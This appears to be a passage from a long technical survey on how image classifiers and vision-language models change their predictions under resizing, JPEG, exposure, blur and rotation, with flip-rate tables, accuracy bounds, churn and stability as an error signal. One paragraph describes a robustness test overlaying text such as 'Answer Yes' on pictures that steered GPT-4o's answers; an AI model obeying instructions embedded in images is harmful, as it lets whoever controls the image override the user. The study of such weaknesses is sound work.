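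The differences in the last column probably come partly from preprocessing. LLaVA-1.5 reduces pictures to 336 by 336 pixels, which largely cancels the resizing, whereas the number of tokens Qwen2.5-VL produces depends on the picture's size. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) tested ten models under changes of resolution. For seven of them, wrong answers were less stable on small images than on large ones, while image size made little difference to the stability of correct answers.

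Rosenfeld and colleagues report a much higher headline figure, with at least one of 27 changes altering the answer on about a third of the images, and on 93% for GPT-4o. The 27 changes include rotations by 30° and red text across the picture, such as "Answer 'Yes'". The text accounts for nearly all of GPT-4o's 93%. A model that follows it has a security problem, but the text also changes the picture's content, so the figure is little evidence of how models respond to ordinary image processing.

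Models tend to change their answers more on some kinds of question than on others. On another benchmark, at least one shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer for 31% of the images when the question was about counting and for 14% when it was about the overall scene. *When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion* (2025) found a similar pattern with compression, which made models much worse at counting but hardly any worse at naming a fruit. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) compared nine models at four JPEG settings whose differences people barely notice. Changing the setting reordered the models' ranking on a test of relative depth, but swapped only one pair of models on a test about meaning.

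Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that stable answers were more likely to be correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 88% of the images whose answers stayed the same after the visual changes, compared with 79% overall. The stability of small open models' answers also helped predict when Gemini 2.0 Flash was right. At 92% precision, a predictor based on this stability identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21% using Gemini's own confidence.

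### When the answer stays the same

*Same Answer, Different Representations* repeated much of this test on Qwen3-VL-2B, with similar results. Shifts changed 6.2% of the answers, crops and padding 6.5%, and rotations 12.2%. Most of the changes canceled out when accuracy was calculated. Across 27,944 shifted pictures, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, a net loss of 0.3 percentage points. Qiao and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger run of their shuffling test, where 4.7% of the answers changed and accuracy changed by 0.17 percentage points.

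The researchers mainly wanted to know what happens inside the model when its answer does not change. They recorded the embedding at the last token before the answer and computed its cosine similarity to the embedding at the same point for the original picture (1 means that the two point in the same direction). The average was 0.989 for shifts, 0.963 for rotations and 0.866 for text telling the model which option to choose. They also measured how far each change moved the embedding of a freely written answer, as a percentage of the typical distance between the embeddings for two unrelated pictures. Shifts moved it by 4%, rotations by 9% and the text by 78%.

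They conclude that a stable answer can hide a large internal change. The evidence for this is convincing for the text, since about four in five answers stayed the same despite it, although the 78% partly reflects differences in how the model worded its reply. The evidence is much weaker for ordinary changes, where the average movement was small, though it varied enough between pictures that some must have moved several times as far. For such changes, a shrinking margin is probably the more useful warning sign.

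### Exposure, blur and JPEG

Jung and colleagues tested longer answers, in which the model reasons in writing before it chooses. They made pictures brighter or darker by 0.45 to 0.65 photographic stops (roughly 37% to 57% more light or 27% to 36% less), a much larger change than the 10% used in the classifier tests. They made 15 such variants for each question and counted the question as flipped if any of them changed the answer.

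| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Questions with a changed answer in 15 tries | Possible average rate per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% | 0.7% to 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% | 1.6% to 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% | 4.2% to 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% | 6.3% to 62.4% |

The last column is calculated from the third, the share of flipped questions ($R$). The rate per try ($q$) is lowest if all questions are equally likely to flip, in which case $1-(1-q)^{15} = R$. It is highest if the affected questions flip on every try, in which case it equals $R$. The 9.6% for GPT-5.5 could therefore mean that a single exposure change alters fewer than 1 answer in 100.

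Jung and colleagues don't report how often the two commercial models change their answers on identical runs, and over 15 tries a random change could easily be mistaken for an effect of exposure. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 41 questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B also changed its answer on 31 of them, compared with about 20 expected by chance. This shows that the two models struggle with the same questions, but hard questions are also the most likely to get different answers on identical runs, so the overlap doesn't rule out random variation.

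The open models ran without randomness, so the image changes caused their flips. The flip rates below are for some of the other image changes, again from repeated tries on each image.

| Change | Task | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG twice, at quality 85–95 and 72–85 | Science questions | 43.6% | 66.4% |
| Exposure | Science questions | 42.7% | 61.9% |
| Exposure | Robot scenes | 19.1% | 26.3% |
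| Motion blur | Robot scenes | 16.8% | 33.0% |
| Defocus blur | Medical images | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Rotation by 1.5° to 4° | Medical images | 57.3% | 63.0% |

The task mattered more than the type of change: the same exposure shift flipped more than twice as many science questions as robot ones.

In one robot scene, Qwen3-VL-8B produced identical text for both versions of the picture until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other, and it ended with different predictions. The texts usually diverge where the model gives two tokens similar probabilities. The top two probabilities were less than 0.3 apart at 93% of the tokens where the texts diverged, compared with 12% of other tokens.

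Yet the model's certainty on the original picture hardly predicted which questions would flip. The share that flipped stayed between 48% and 60% regardless of the original margin. For the one-word answers that Rosenfeld and colleagues studied, however, confidence and stability had a correlation of 0.76. The difference is probably due to length, because a reasoned answer depends on hundreds of token choices instead of one, and any of them may be nearly tied.

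### Steering the answer back

Jung and colleagues also propose a method, FlipDir, for recovering the original answer without retraining the model.

1. They collect pairs of pictures, an original and a variant that flipped the answer, and record the model's hidden state for both. This is the list of numbers at one layer, taken at the last token of the question.
2. They subtract the two states in each pair and find the eight directions that best summarize the differences.
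3. While the model writes an answer to a new picture, they watch the gap between its two most likely next tokens. If the gap falls below 0.3, they weaken the part of the hidden state that lies along those eight directions, and continue until the gap exceeds 0.7.

If $h$ is the hidden state and the columns of $U$ are the eight directions, the adjusted state is

$$h' = h - \alpha\, U U^{\top} h$$

where $\alpha = 1$ removes that part completely and a smaller value removes some of it.

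On Qwen3-VL-8B with JPEG compression, this method recovered 66.3% of the flipped answers but changed 12.9% of those that compression had not changed. If the answers for a share $f$ of pictures would flip, the method recovers $0.663f$ and disturbs $0.129(1-f)$, so it recovers more answers than it disturbs only when $f$ is above 16%. For Gemma-3-12B the threshold is 36%. The per-shift flip rates in the earlier tests were far below both thresholds.

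FlipDir scored higher than three existing methods in all 18 combinations of model, task and change, by an average of 2.8 points on a measure that combines recovery and preservation. The comparison favored FlipDir, because Jung and colleagues tuned it separately for each combination but ran two of the other methods, LEAD and VTI, at their recommended settings. A user would have to know in advance which kind of change to expect. They would also need access to the model's hidden states, so the method can't be used on commercial models behind an online service. FlipDir also restores the original answer when that answer was wrong.

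### Finding items on a screen

Some models operate a computer from screenshots and must find the right button before clicking it. They locate things rather than classify images, but their answers might also change when a website looks slightly different. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter models, all derived from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 390 steps from real web pages. It tested each model on each step with two kinds of instruction, both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 4,680 comparisons for each change.

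| Change | Outcomes changed | Hit to miss | Miss to hit | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New style | 698 (14.9%) | 378 | 320 | 1.2 points |
| Page at 70% zoom | 726 (15.5%) | 485 | 241 | 5.2 points |
| Smaller text | 500 (10.7%) | 267 | 233 | 0.7 points |

Style and zoom changes altered nearly the same number of outcomes, but zoom reduced accuracy four times as much. Part of that drop is expected, because a button at 70% zoom has half its former area and is harder to hit. The style change rearranged buttons as well as changing their appearance. The table omits clicks that moved from one wrong place to another, so it understates how unstable the models' behavior was. Training one model further on up to 25,000 screenshots, including altered ones, didn't make it more stable.

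### Larger and newer models

Within families of open models, larger models have been more accurate but not clearly more stable. The figures below are from *Same Answer, Different Representations*. The last column includes the misleading text, so it overstates the effect of ordinary changes.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Images with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 61.7% | 37.6% |
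| Qwen3-VL | 4 billion | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5 billion | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 billion | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3 | 4 billion | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 53.0% | 67.1% |

The steadiest model is also the least accurate, perhaps because it often chooses the same option whatever the picture shows. Results from Qwen2.5-VL suggest the opposite pattern, since the 7-billion-parameter version changed fewer answers than the 3-billion-parameter version in nearly every test by Rosenfeld and colleagues.

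In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) compared SmolVLM2, a compact model with 500 million parameters, with a compressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B. After Erol blurred 100 pictures that both models had got right, each model got three wrong, though not the same three. With so few errors, each model's true loss of accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 7 percentage points. Erol also cautions that the study covers only one pair of models, which differ in size, numerical precision and design all at once. The pictures were also likely to be easy ones, because the compact model had got them all right before they were blurred.

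There is little evidence on commercial models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed their answers much less often than the two open models on the same kind of question, even with random variation counted as changes, so the best models probably are steadier. But they differ from the open models in size, training data and method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale or of language training. *BRUCE* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 on increasingly damaged scientific pictures and found that high accuracy on clean pictures didn't always mean high accuracy on damaged ones. However, Claude scored 0% on one set of chemistry questions with clean pictures, which raises doubts about the scoring.

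Lee and colleagues report the only results here for a very large open language model. They attached a vision encoder to GLM-5.3 and found that moderate noise and changes in brightness or saturation caused no clear loss of accuracy, but they did not count flips. The same model answered 42% of the questions correctly without a picture and 63% with one. A strong language model can therefore appear stable without using the image any better, like the classifier that labels everything "water bottle". Paired pictures like those in NaturalBench guard against this, but no one seems to have tested the newest commercial models on them with a repeat baseline.

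## Does higher benchmark accuracy mean steadier predictions?

More accurate classifiers tend to be steadier, but a benchmark score sets only loose limits on how many predicted labels will change. In Michaeli and Soudry's experiment with shifted images, the two versions of XCiT-Nano were almost equally accurate, yet one changed about 20 times as many labels as the other.

### The flip rates that accuracy allows

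Suppose someone tests a classifier on clean images and then on recompressed copies, and the correct label of every image stays the same. Let $a_1$ be the accuracy on the clean images and $a_2$ the accuracy on the copies. Let $r$ be the share of images that go from right to wrong, $w$ the share that go from wrong to right, and $o$ the share that go from one wrong label to another. If $F$ is the flip rate, then

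$$a_2 - a_1 = w - r \qquad \text{and} \qquad F = r + w + o$$

The accuracies alone then limit the flip rate from both sides.

1. The sum $r + w$ is at least as large as the difference between $r$ and $w$, so $F \ge |a_2 - a_1|$.
2. The images in $r$ have wrong labels on the copies, so $r \le 1 - a_2$. The images in $w$ and $o$ had wrong labels at the start, so $w + o \le 1 - a_1$. Adding the two gives an upper limit.

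$$|a_2 - a_1| \;\le\; F \;\le\; (1 - a_1) + (1 - a_2)$$

If the classifier's accuracy is 90% before recompression and 89% after, its flip rate is between 1% and 21%. Out of 1,000 images, it gets 100 wrong before and 110 wrong after. The flip rate is 1% if the original 100 keep their wrong labels and 10 more images go wrong. It is 21% if all 100 become right and 110 different images go wrong.

| Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on changed images | Lowest possible flip rate | Highest possible flip rate |
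|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 53% | 1% | 93% |
| 76% | 75% | 1% | 49% |
| 90% | 89% | 1% | 21% |
| 99% | 98% | 1% | 3% |

The upper limit on label flips approaches zero as both accuracies approach 100%, so a classifier that is nearly perfect on both sets of images has to be steady. But a benchmark score usually covers only the clean images. A classifier could be 99% accurate on those and still flip most of its labels on the copies, if its accuracy on the copies were very low. The upper limit also fails if the image change alters the correct label, because the classifier can then change its label and be right both times.

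For yes-or-no questions, $o$ is always zero, and the two equations determine $r$ and $w$ exactly. Qiao and colleagues tested this kind of model on 192 questions while rounding its internal representation of each image to fewer bits. At 8 bits, seven answers changed and the model got one fewer question right, so four answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. At 6 bits, 64 answers changed and the model got 26 fewer questions right, so 45 answers went from right to wrong and 19 from wrong to right. Even this sharp drop in accuracy understated the number of correct answers lost, because the newly correct answers offset some of them.

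### Three JPEG qualities with nearly equal accuracy

The JPEG test by Cidon and colleagues is the clearest case with ordinary image processing. They used the same software to save each raw photograph from the iPhone and the Samsung in their five-phone experiment at three JPEG quality settings.

| JPEG quality | Average file size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.05 MB | 54.0% |
| 85 | 0.65 MB | 54.3% |
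| 50 | 0.25 MB | 54.5% |

In the test at quality 50, 7.6% of the photographs got contradictory labels. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss this, and could choose that setting to save more than 90% of the storage, expecting no drawback.

The 7.6% figure covers three versions of each photograph. The classifier gets an unstable photograph right in either one or two of them, so exactly two of the three pairs of settings give one right answer and one wrong one. On average, then, two thirds of 7.6%, or about 5.1%, of photographs change between right and wrong from one setting to another. The full flip rate, which also includes changes from one wrong label to another, must be at least that high. The average difference in accuracy between two settings is 0.33 points, so about 15 times as many photographs changed between right and wrong as were needed to produce that difference.

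### Correlations between accuracy and steadiness

Kalita and Singh compared accuracy with steadiness across 16 combinations of four convolutional networks and four datasets. Their consistency score averages two numbers for each image: the share of six mild changes that leave the label as it was, and 1 minus the average change in softmax confidence. The correlation between accuracy and the mean score was 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.87. Differences in accuracy account for about a third of the variation in the score ($0.59^2 \approx 0.35$).

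In their results for individual networks, ranking the four networks by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by consistency on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. On both Intel-Scene and the retinal scans, however, the least accurate network was the most consistent, and on Intel-Scene the most accurate network was also the least consistent. These reversals may be due to chance, since there are only four networks per dataset and the best and worst on Intel-Scene differ by only 1.1 points of accuracy.

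Accuracy on one task is a poor guide to steadiness on another. ResNet-50 was 88.3% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 62.3% on the retinal scans, but on both datasets each image change flipped about 7% of its labels on average. Leaving out the rotation that didn't alter the scans raises the average for the scans to about 8%.

Kalita and Singh also report a much higher correlation. They gave 13 networks new final layers for CIFAR-10 and found a rank correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on corrupted ones. Once they took clean accuracy into account, the consistency score added almost nothing to the prediction of accuracy on corrupted images.

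The two correlations are compatible because the 0.99 concerns averages and the 0.59 mainly concerns individual decisions. Suppose two networks both drop from 90% accuracy to 85% under noise. They rank equally on clean and noisy accuracy, but the noise may have changed 5% of one network's predicted labels and 25% of the other's. The gap between 0.99 and 0.59 also overstates the difference, because the 0.99 comes from one dataset and the 0.59 combines four. On CIFAR-10 alone, accuracy and consistency correlated well.

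### Accuracy on the line

There is good evidence that accuracy on familiar images predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained about 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor lookups to deep networks. They tested each model on new images from the same source as its training images, and on images that came from another source or were artificially corrupted. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains.

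| Training images | Unfamiliar test images | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | A newly collected version of the ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | A newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with altered brightness | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data generally moved it along the line. Accuracy was usually lower on the unfamiliar images, but by a predictable amount. Miller and colleagues show clean lines for eight of the 19 corruptions in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, and JPEG compression is not one of them.

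The lines are straight only after the accuracies are rescaled with $\Phi^{-1}$. This function converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

Miller and colleagues also offer a simple model of why a line appears. Suppose there are two classes, and the images of each form a round cloud of points in a space with $d$ dimensions. The centers of the clouds are at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and each cloud has spread $\sigma$. The unfamiliar images differ in three respects: the distance between the centers changes by a factor $\alpha$, the centers move apart by an amount $\beta$ along a random direction $\Delta$, and the spread changes by a factor $\gamma$. For a linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1, the accuracy on the original images is $\Phi(\theta \cdot \mu / \sigma)$. Substituting the new centers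 and spread gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original accuracy}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta \cdot \Delta$$

In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so $\theta \cdot \Delta$ is typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or roughly 0.003 for the 150,528 input values of ResNet-50. The last term is therefore close to zero, and every classifier is near a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, one classifier's accuracy drops from 97.7% to 91.9%, and another's drops from 84.1% to 75.8%.

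The argument fails if someone chooses the direction $\Delta$ to suit a particular classifier, as an attacker would. It can also fail if the clouds change shape. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, while Gaussian noise adds variation equally in all directions. Miller and colleagues checked this explanation by adding noise that varied in the same way as the CIFAR-10 images, and the fit improved from 0.44 to 0.93.

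*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) supports the general pattern. It scored 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities, including accuracy, calibration and robustness to corruptions. Most of the qualities improved together, and training on more data improved nearly all of them. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a reasonable first filter when choosing between similar models for a similar task.

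### Equal accuracy, different behavior

The opposing argument starts from underspecification, which means that many different networks can fit the same data equally well, and the training data and benchmark don't determine which one a training run will produce. D'Amour and colleagues gave the standard account in 2022, summarized in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026). They found that one training procedure can produce models that are equally accurate on ordinary test data but behave differently in stress tests, which change the inputs in a controlled way. They concluded that stress tests, rather than benchmark accuracy, should decide whether a model is credible. According to *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), researchers have since used such tests to show the consequences of underspecification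 in medical imaging and clinical prediction.

Miller and colleagues themselves found an example in models they trained to detect tumors in images of breast cancer tissue. They tested the models on images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the variation. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph the tissue, so switching hospitals is closer to a change of processing than of content.

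In Hesse and colleagues' results, several groups of models have similar accuracy but different robustness. They measure robustness as accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones, so 100% would mean no loss of accuracy.

| Models compared | Clean accuracy | Share of accuracy kept on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks; transformers | 81%; 81% | 62%; 69% |
| Trained on labeled images; also on unlabeled ones | 80%; 82% | 58%; 45% |
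| Standard training; a newer recipe called A2 | 79%; 80% | 50%; 6% |

In the second row, accuracy is higher and robustness is lower, although the statistical evidence for that drop is weak. The last row shows by far the largest gap. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the newer recipe fits the networks too closely to the training images. But a network that keeps only 6% of its 80% accuracy on corrupted images classifies about 5% of them correctly, which is so low for a modern network that I would not rule out a fault in the evaluation. The gap between convolutional networks and transformers is smaller and easier to believe.

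Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023) found in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* that models with equal accuracy can also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make, their calibration and how much their internal features change when the image does. None of these comparisons counts flips, so the two versions of XCiT-Nano are more direct evidence. The XCiT experiment also shows that a less accurate network can be steadier, because the modified XCiT-Nano changed far fewer labels than the original XCiT-Small.

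Underspecification also makes small differences in accuracy harder to interpret. Training the same network twice with different random seeds, the numbers that set details such as its starting parameters, gives two slightly different models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates that in medical imaging, if results vary by 1% between seeds, a claim of superiority based on a lead of about 1 point is likely to be false, however large the test set. The lead has to exceed 3 points before the claim is reasonably safe. The paper calls for large-scale experiments because it is still unclear how much results vary on large test sets.

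### What the line can hide

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the straight lines came partly from averaging over very different images. They trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on familiar X-rays and accuracy on unfamiliar ones was 0.86. The researchers then searched for a large subset of the unfamiliar X-rays on which the correlation was as low as possible. They found a subset of 55,000, or 77%, on which it was −0.60, so the models that did better on familiar X-rays tended to do worse on these.

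The trend can be negative on 77% of the images and positive overall if the better models gain enough on the remaining 23%. For each point of accuracy they lose on the 77%, they must gain more than roughly 3.3 points on the rest ($77/23 \approx 3.3$).

Several checks make it unlikely that a search over thousands of images produced such a subset by luck. Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The negative trend remained when the two groups had entirely different architectures, though its strength changed. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets and was near zero in the images misclassified most often. The size of the effect varied widely between datasets, however. For recognizing objects in sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was only 6% of the images. Vision-language models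 that had not been trained specifically on these datasets showed no reversal.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies one way that higher accuracy on familiar images can come with lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Its models learned to classify digits whose color was a misleading clue to the label. Accuracy on both kinds of image rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, models that did better on familiar images did worse on unfamiliar ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports that some of the training methods that give the highest accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images, make it harder to detect pictures that belong to none of a classifier's classes.

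These studies examine changes in hospital, style or subject rather than resizing or recompression. They weaken the claim that better benchmark scores bring better performance everywhere, but they don't show that more accurate models' predictions flip more often under ordinary processing. I know of no study that plots flip rates against accuracy for hundreds of models, which would be the most direct test.

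### When individual changes matter

Flips matter little to someone who only needs a total, such as the share of photographs in an archive that show a dog, as long as flips to "dog" and flips away from it roughly cancel. They matter much more when someone compares two predictions about the same thing.

A user who photographs the same object twice expects the same label both times. The network's average accuracy doesn't help that user if the labels differ, as they did for the water bottle that Cidon and colleagues photographed. Similarly, if an archive has recompressed its images and the flip rate is 5%, an auditor who reruns 10,000 old decisions will fail to reproduce 500 of them, even if accuracy is unchanged.

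In medical follow-up, a flipped prediction can look like a change in the patient. Suppose 1,000 patients each have two scans, and the classifier detects all 20 cases where the patient's condition really changed. If differences in processing between the two scans flip the label for 5% of the other 980 patients, they create 49 false changes. About 70% of the apparent changes (49 of 69) would then come from the processing, even though the classifier could be equally accurate at both visits.

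The same issue arises when one version of a model replaces another, except that the image stays fixed and the model changes. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines churn as the share of examples on which the two versions disagree. For versions with 90% and 91% accuracy, it gives a range of 1% to 19%, which matches the limits derived above. Users usually mind changes from right to wrong the most. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all images that change in this way, which is $r$ in the equations above. An upgrade from 90% to 91% accuracy could have a negative flip rate anywhere from 0% to 9%, because the new version is wrong on only 9% of the images.

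Even a few such errors can do harm. People learn which cases a model handles well, and *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) argues that they lose trust when a new version fails on those cases. New errors can also disrupt other software that relies on the labels. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) adds that new errors are most likely when the new version has extra classes. Developers can reduce negative flips but probably can't eliminate them. The 2023 paper found that eliminating them was infeasible even when training a single model, between one pass through the training data and the next.

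## Is a stable prediction more likely to be correct?

Stable predictions are correct more often than unstable ones. However, a classifier's softmax confidence usually separates correct predictions from incorrect ones better, and it needs no extra images. Measuring stability helps mainly when the confidence is misleading, as it often is on noisy images.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, use two photographs to illustrate why a stable prediction might be more likely to be correct. A classifier labels both with the same confidence, one correctly and one wrongly. When they mirror, blur or recolor the photographs, the probabilities stay fairly steady for the correctly labeled photograph and fluctuate for the other. In the tests of vision-language models described earlier, stable answers were right 88% of the time, compared with an average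 of 79%. But stable answers may simply be the confident ones, so a stability check is worth running only if it finds errors that the confidence on the original picture misses.

### Three stability scores

Kalita and Singh tested this with the same six mild changes as in their flip-rate experiments. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the label of clean image $i$ and $c_i$ its softmax confidence, and let $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$ and $c_i^{(k)}$ be the label and confidence after change $k$. With $K$ changes, label stability is the share of changes that leave the label as it was:

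$$S_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{(k)} = \hat{y}_i\right]$$

Confidence deviation is the average amount by which the confidence moves, up or down:

$$D_i = \frac{|c_i^{(1)} - c_i| + |c_i^{(2)} - c_i| + \dots + |c_i^{(K)} - c_i|}{K}$$

The combined score, which the previous section compared with accuracy, gives the two equal weight:

$$C_i = \tfrac{1}{2}S_i + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D_i)$$

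Suppose a classifier labels a picture "cat", five of the six changes do not change the label, and the confidence moves by 7 percentage points on average. Label stability is then 0.83, confidence deviation is 0.07, and the combined score is 0.88.

Confidence deviation does not depend on which label has the highest confidence, so it is zero if the prediction changes from "cat" at 60% to "dog" at 60%. Kalita and Singh also tried two definitions that respond to such a switch, and other weights for the two parts, but these made little difference to the results below.

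### Stability compared with confidence

They measured how well each score detects errors with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. These are the averages for the four convolutional networks with frozen layers:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Intel-Scene | OCTMNIST | All |
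|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.876 |
| Combined score | 0.802 | 0.918 | 0.861 | 0.693 | 0.819 |
| Label stability | 0.737 | 0.766 | 0.683 | 0.616 | 0.700 |

The combined score did worse than softmax confidence for all 16 pairs of network and dataset. Label stability did worst, partly because it can't rank images that tie. On STL-10, every network had an average label stability of at least 0.974. If an image's label flips even once, that lowers its score by at least 1/6, so at least 84% of the images must have tied at a perfect score, and label stability can't separate any wrong predictions among them from the correct ones.

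The order was the same, on average, in the other groups of models:

| Models | Softmax confidence | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Three vision transformers, four datasets | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| 14 networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| 13 varied networks with new final layers for CIFAR-10 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Networks with five final layers each, averaged | 0.854 | 0.786 |

The combined score did better in 6 of 36 runs with transformers, all on STL-10, and in 3 of 42 runs with the networks trained on CIFAR-10. It also requires the classifier to process seven images instead of one, which took 8 to 15 times as long in practice.

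A stability check would be most valuable for catching confident errors, since a system that accepts every confident prediction lets them through, but it didn't help there either. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, about 15 in 600 were wrong, and label stability detected these errors no better than chance (0.508). The combined score reached 0.692 and the margin 0.773.

Most of these experiments used small images, and they all come from a single preprint. In an independent study, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt et al. compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets and found that none of the advanced ones consistently outperformed plain softmax, although the comparison doesn't isolate stability. Vision-language models may be different. As described earlier, the stability of small open models identified more of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers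 than Gemini's own confidence did.

### Why stability adds so little

A label flips only if the logits move far enough to overcome the margin, and the margin is already part of the clean output. Stability can therefore add information only if the logits of right and wrong predictions move differently. Kalita and Singh prove that if, among images with the same clean logits $z$, the displacement is unrelated to whether the label is right, then

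$$P(\text{correct} \mid z, S, D) = P(\text{correct} \mid z)$$

and no score that uses stability can beat the best score based on the clean logits alone.

To test whether this condition roughly holds, they sorted the images in each run into ten groups by margin and checked whether correct predictions had smaller displacements within each group. The average AUROC over 84 runs was 0.515, and it was above 0.5 in only 37 of them. Suppose two images both have a margin of 0.6, but only one prediction is correct. Recompression moves the logits of both about equally far, so a flip mostly indicates that the margin was small, which was already known before recompression.

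However, this test used only the average length of the displacement, and its direction could still be informative. Bahat and Shakhnarovich's results are consistent with that. They made five altered versions of each STL-10 picture (mirrored, blurred sideways, in grayscale, with higher contrast and with adjusted brightness) and measured how much the probabilities changed. The best single alteration, mirroring, gave an AUROC of 0.809, practically the same as the 0.807 for softmax confidence. They then trained a small network to predict errors from the highest logits of the original and all five altered versions, and this detector reached 0.846.

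Some of that gain came from the training, since a similar detector given only the original image's logits reached 0.813. The altered versions added the remaining 0.033. They added 0.016 on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, and 0.009 on ImageNet with a classifier that was 81% accurate. To get these gains, someone must first collect labeled examples of the classifier's mistakes. Nothing restricted how the detector used the logits, so part of the gain may also come from averaging the versions rather than from their disagreement.

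Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found similar redundancy on ImageNet with a signal that requires no altered images. They measured how unusual an image's internal features are compared with those of the training images. Comparing the image only with its predicted class, rather than with all classes, improved error detection by 5.6 percentage points when they used this measure alone. When they combined it with softmax confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because the confidence already contained most of that information. The combination helped most for networks whose confidence alone was a poor guide to correctness.

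### Noisy and attacked images

Kalita and Singh also found cases where stability adds information. They tested the 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with that dataset's standard set of 19 corruptions. On the four kinds of noise, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the combined score outperformed the margin at detecting errors by 0.05 to 0.11. On blurred images, the combined score did worse than the margin by about 0.04.

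Of the six changes, blurring was the most useful for noisy pictures. A stability score based on blurring alone reached 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the label changes, the noise had probably produced the original label. Blurring can affect two noisy images differently even when their logits are the same, depending on how much of the evidence for each label came from the noise.

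The gain largely disappeared when the detector had not seen similar noise before. Kalita and Singh trained detectors to predict errors from confidence, with and without the stability scores, and compared their AUROC on noisy images:

| Images used to train the detector | Gain from adding stability |
|---|---|
| The same corruption | +0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
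| Other corruptions, but no noise | +0.002 |
| Clean images only | +0.009 |

For blur, stability lowered the AUROC by 0.046 when the training images included no blur. A developer who expects sensor noise could collect and label noisy pictures in advance, but the stability check offers little protection against degradation that nobody anticipated. Making the six changes stronger doesn't help, and on clean images it reduced the combined score's AUROC from 0.903 to 0.755.

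Deliberate attacks also inflate confidence. When an attack changed each color value by at most 2 steps out of 255, the combined score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Softmax confidence scored 0.37, worse than chance, because the attack had made the networks very confident in wrong labels. However, an attacker who knows about the check can evade it.

### Stable but wrong

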